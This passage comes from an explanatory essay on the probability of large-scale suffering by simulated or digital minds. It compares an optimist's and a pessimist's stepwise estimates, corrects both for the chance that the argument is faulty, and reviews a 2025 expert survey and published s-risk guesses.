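The last step contributes most to the gap between the two estimates. If the optimist accepted the pessimist's 30% for that step alone, the optimist's estimate would rise from 0.012% to 0.36%. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's 1%, the pessimist's would fall from 17% to 0.58%. The two would therefore learn more from studying how companies are likely to treat sims than from arguing about when somebody will build them. With other inputs, a different step could matter most. For example, an optimist who gave programs only a 0.1% chance of being able to suffer would disagree with the pessimist by a factor of 900 on that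 step.

Both estimates still need the correction for a faulty argument. Suppose each person sees a 10% chance that the whole calculation is misconceived and would then give the event a probability of 1%. The optimist gets

(0.9 × 0.00012) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.11%,

and the pessimist gets

(0.9 × 0.173) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 16%.

The correction multiplies the optimist's figure by nine and lowers the pessimist's by about a tenth. About nine tenths of the optimist's new estimate comes from the assumed 1%, so the optimist should be able to defend that assumption too.

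The optimist's estimate is therefore about 0.1%, and the pessimist's is about 16%. Both are somewhat extreme, because the optimist chose a low number at every step and the pessimist a high one, and each is less likely to be right about all four steps than about any one. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about 8%, while the geometric mean is about 1.3%. Someone who finds the two people equally credible should use the ordinary average to calculate expected harm, but reporting only "8%" hides most of the disagreement.

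A higher threshold would widen the range of estimates. If the event had to be large enough to count as an s-risk, the optimist might give it a 1% chance of growing that large and the pessimist 20%. Their final estimates would be about 0.001% and 3%, which differ by a factor of almost 3,000 instead of about 140.

### What experts have estimated so far

Caviola and Saad surveyed their experts in February and March 2025. They asked only about digital minds created by humans or their successors, with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates of the chance that the first such mind would be created were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median expert expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

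These figures are much closer to the pessimist's first three inputs than to the optimist's, but the sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. The researchers recruited partly through groups that study the subject, and they warn about this bias. The median probability of a digital mind being created by 2040 was 50.5% among digital-minds researchers and 15% among professional forecasters, although only seven forecasters took part. A larger and more representative survey also asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, and their median answer was 2050. This suggests that the makeup of the sample doesn't explain the whole result.

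Someone who accepts the survey's median of 73% for digital minds ever being created would struggle to defend DanielLC's "100%" as the probability that a humanlike sim will ever suffer. The probability could be higher for sims in general, since the survey left out simpler minds and any that aliens might build.

The last step accounts for most of the disagreement in the worked estimate, and the survey gives no figure for it. The experts surveyed disagreed about whether the overall welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Some expected designers to make digital minds happy or the minds to change themselves for the better. Others expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Even a clearly positive total wouldn't rule out mass suffering, because if nine billion of ten billion digital minds were happy, the other billion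 could still be in agony.

Published guesses about s-risks have even less support. In an online discussion, one AI safety researcher guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, but gave no calculation. Dividing the tournament's median extinction estimates by 100 would put s-risks at 0.01% to 0.06% by 2100, although existential risks include more than extinction and the researcher didn't have those estimates in mind.

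In an essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering says that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk. It considers ignoring probabilities below one in a million, a billion or a trillion, but calls any such cut-off somewhat arbitrary. The optimist's estimate of 0.001% is ten times the highest of these cut-offs. But it would fall below one in a billion if the optimist put the chance of a billion sims suffering at one in a million instead of 1%, and didn't allow for the argument being faulty.
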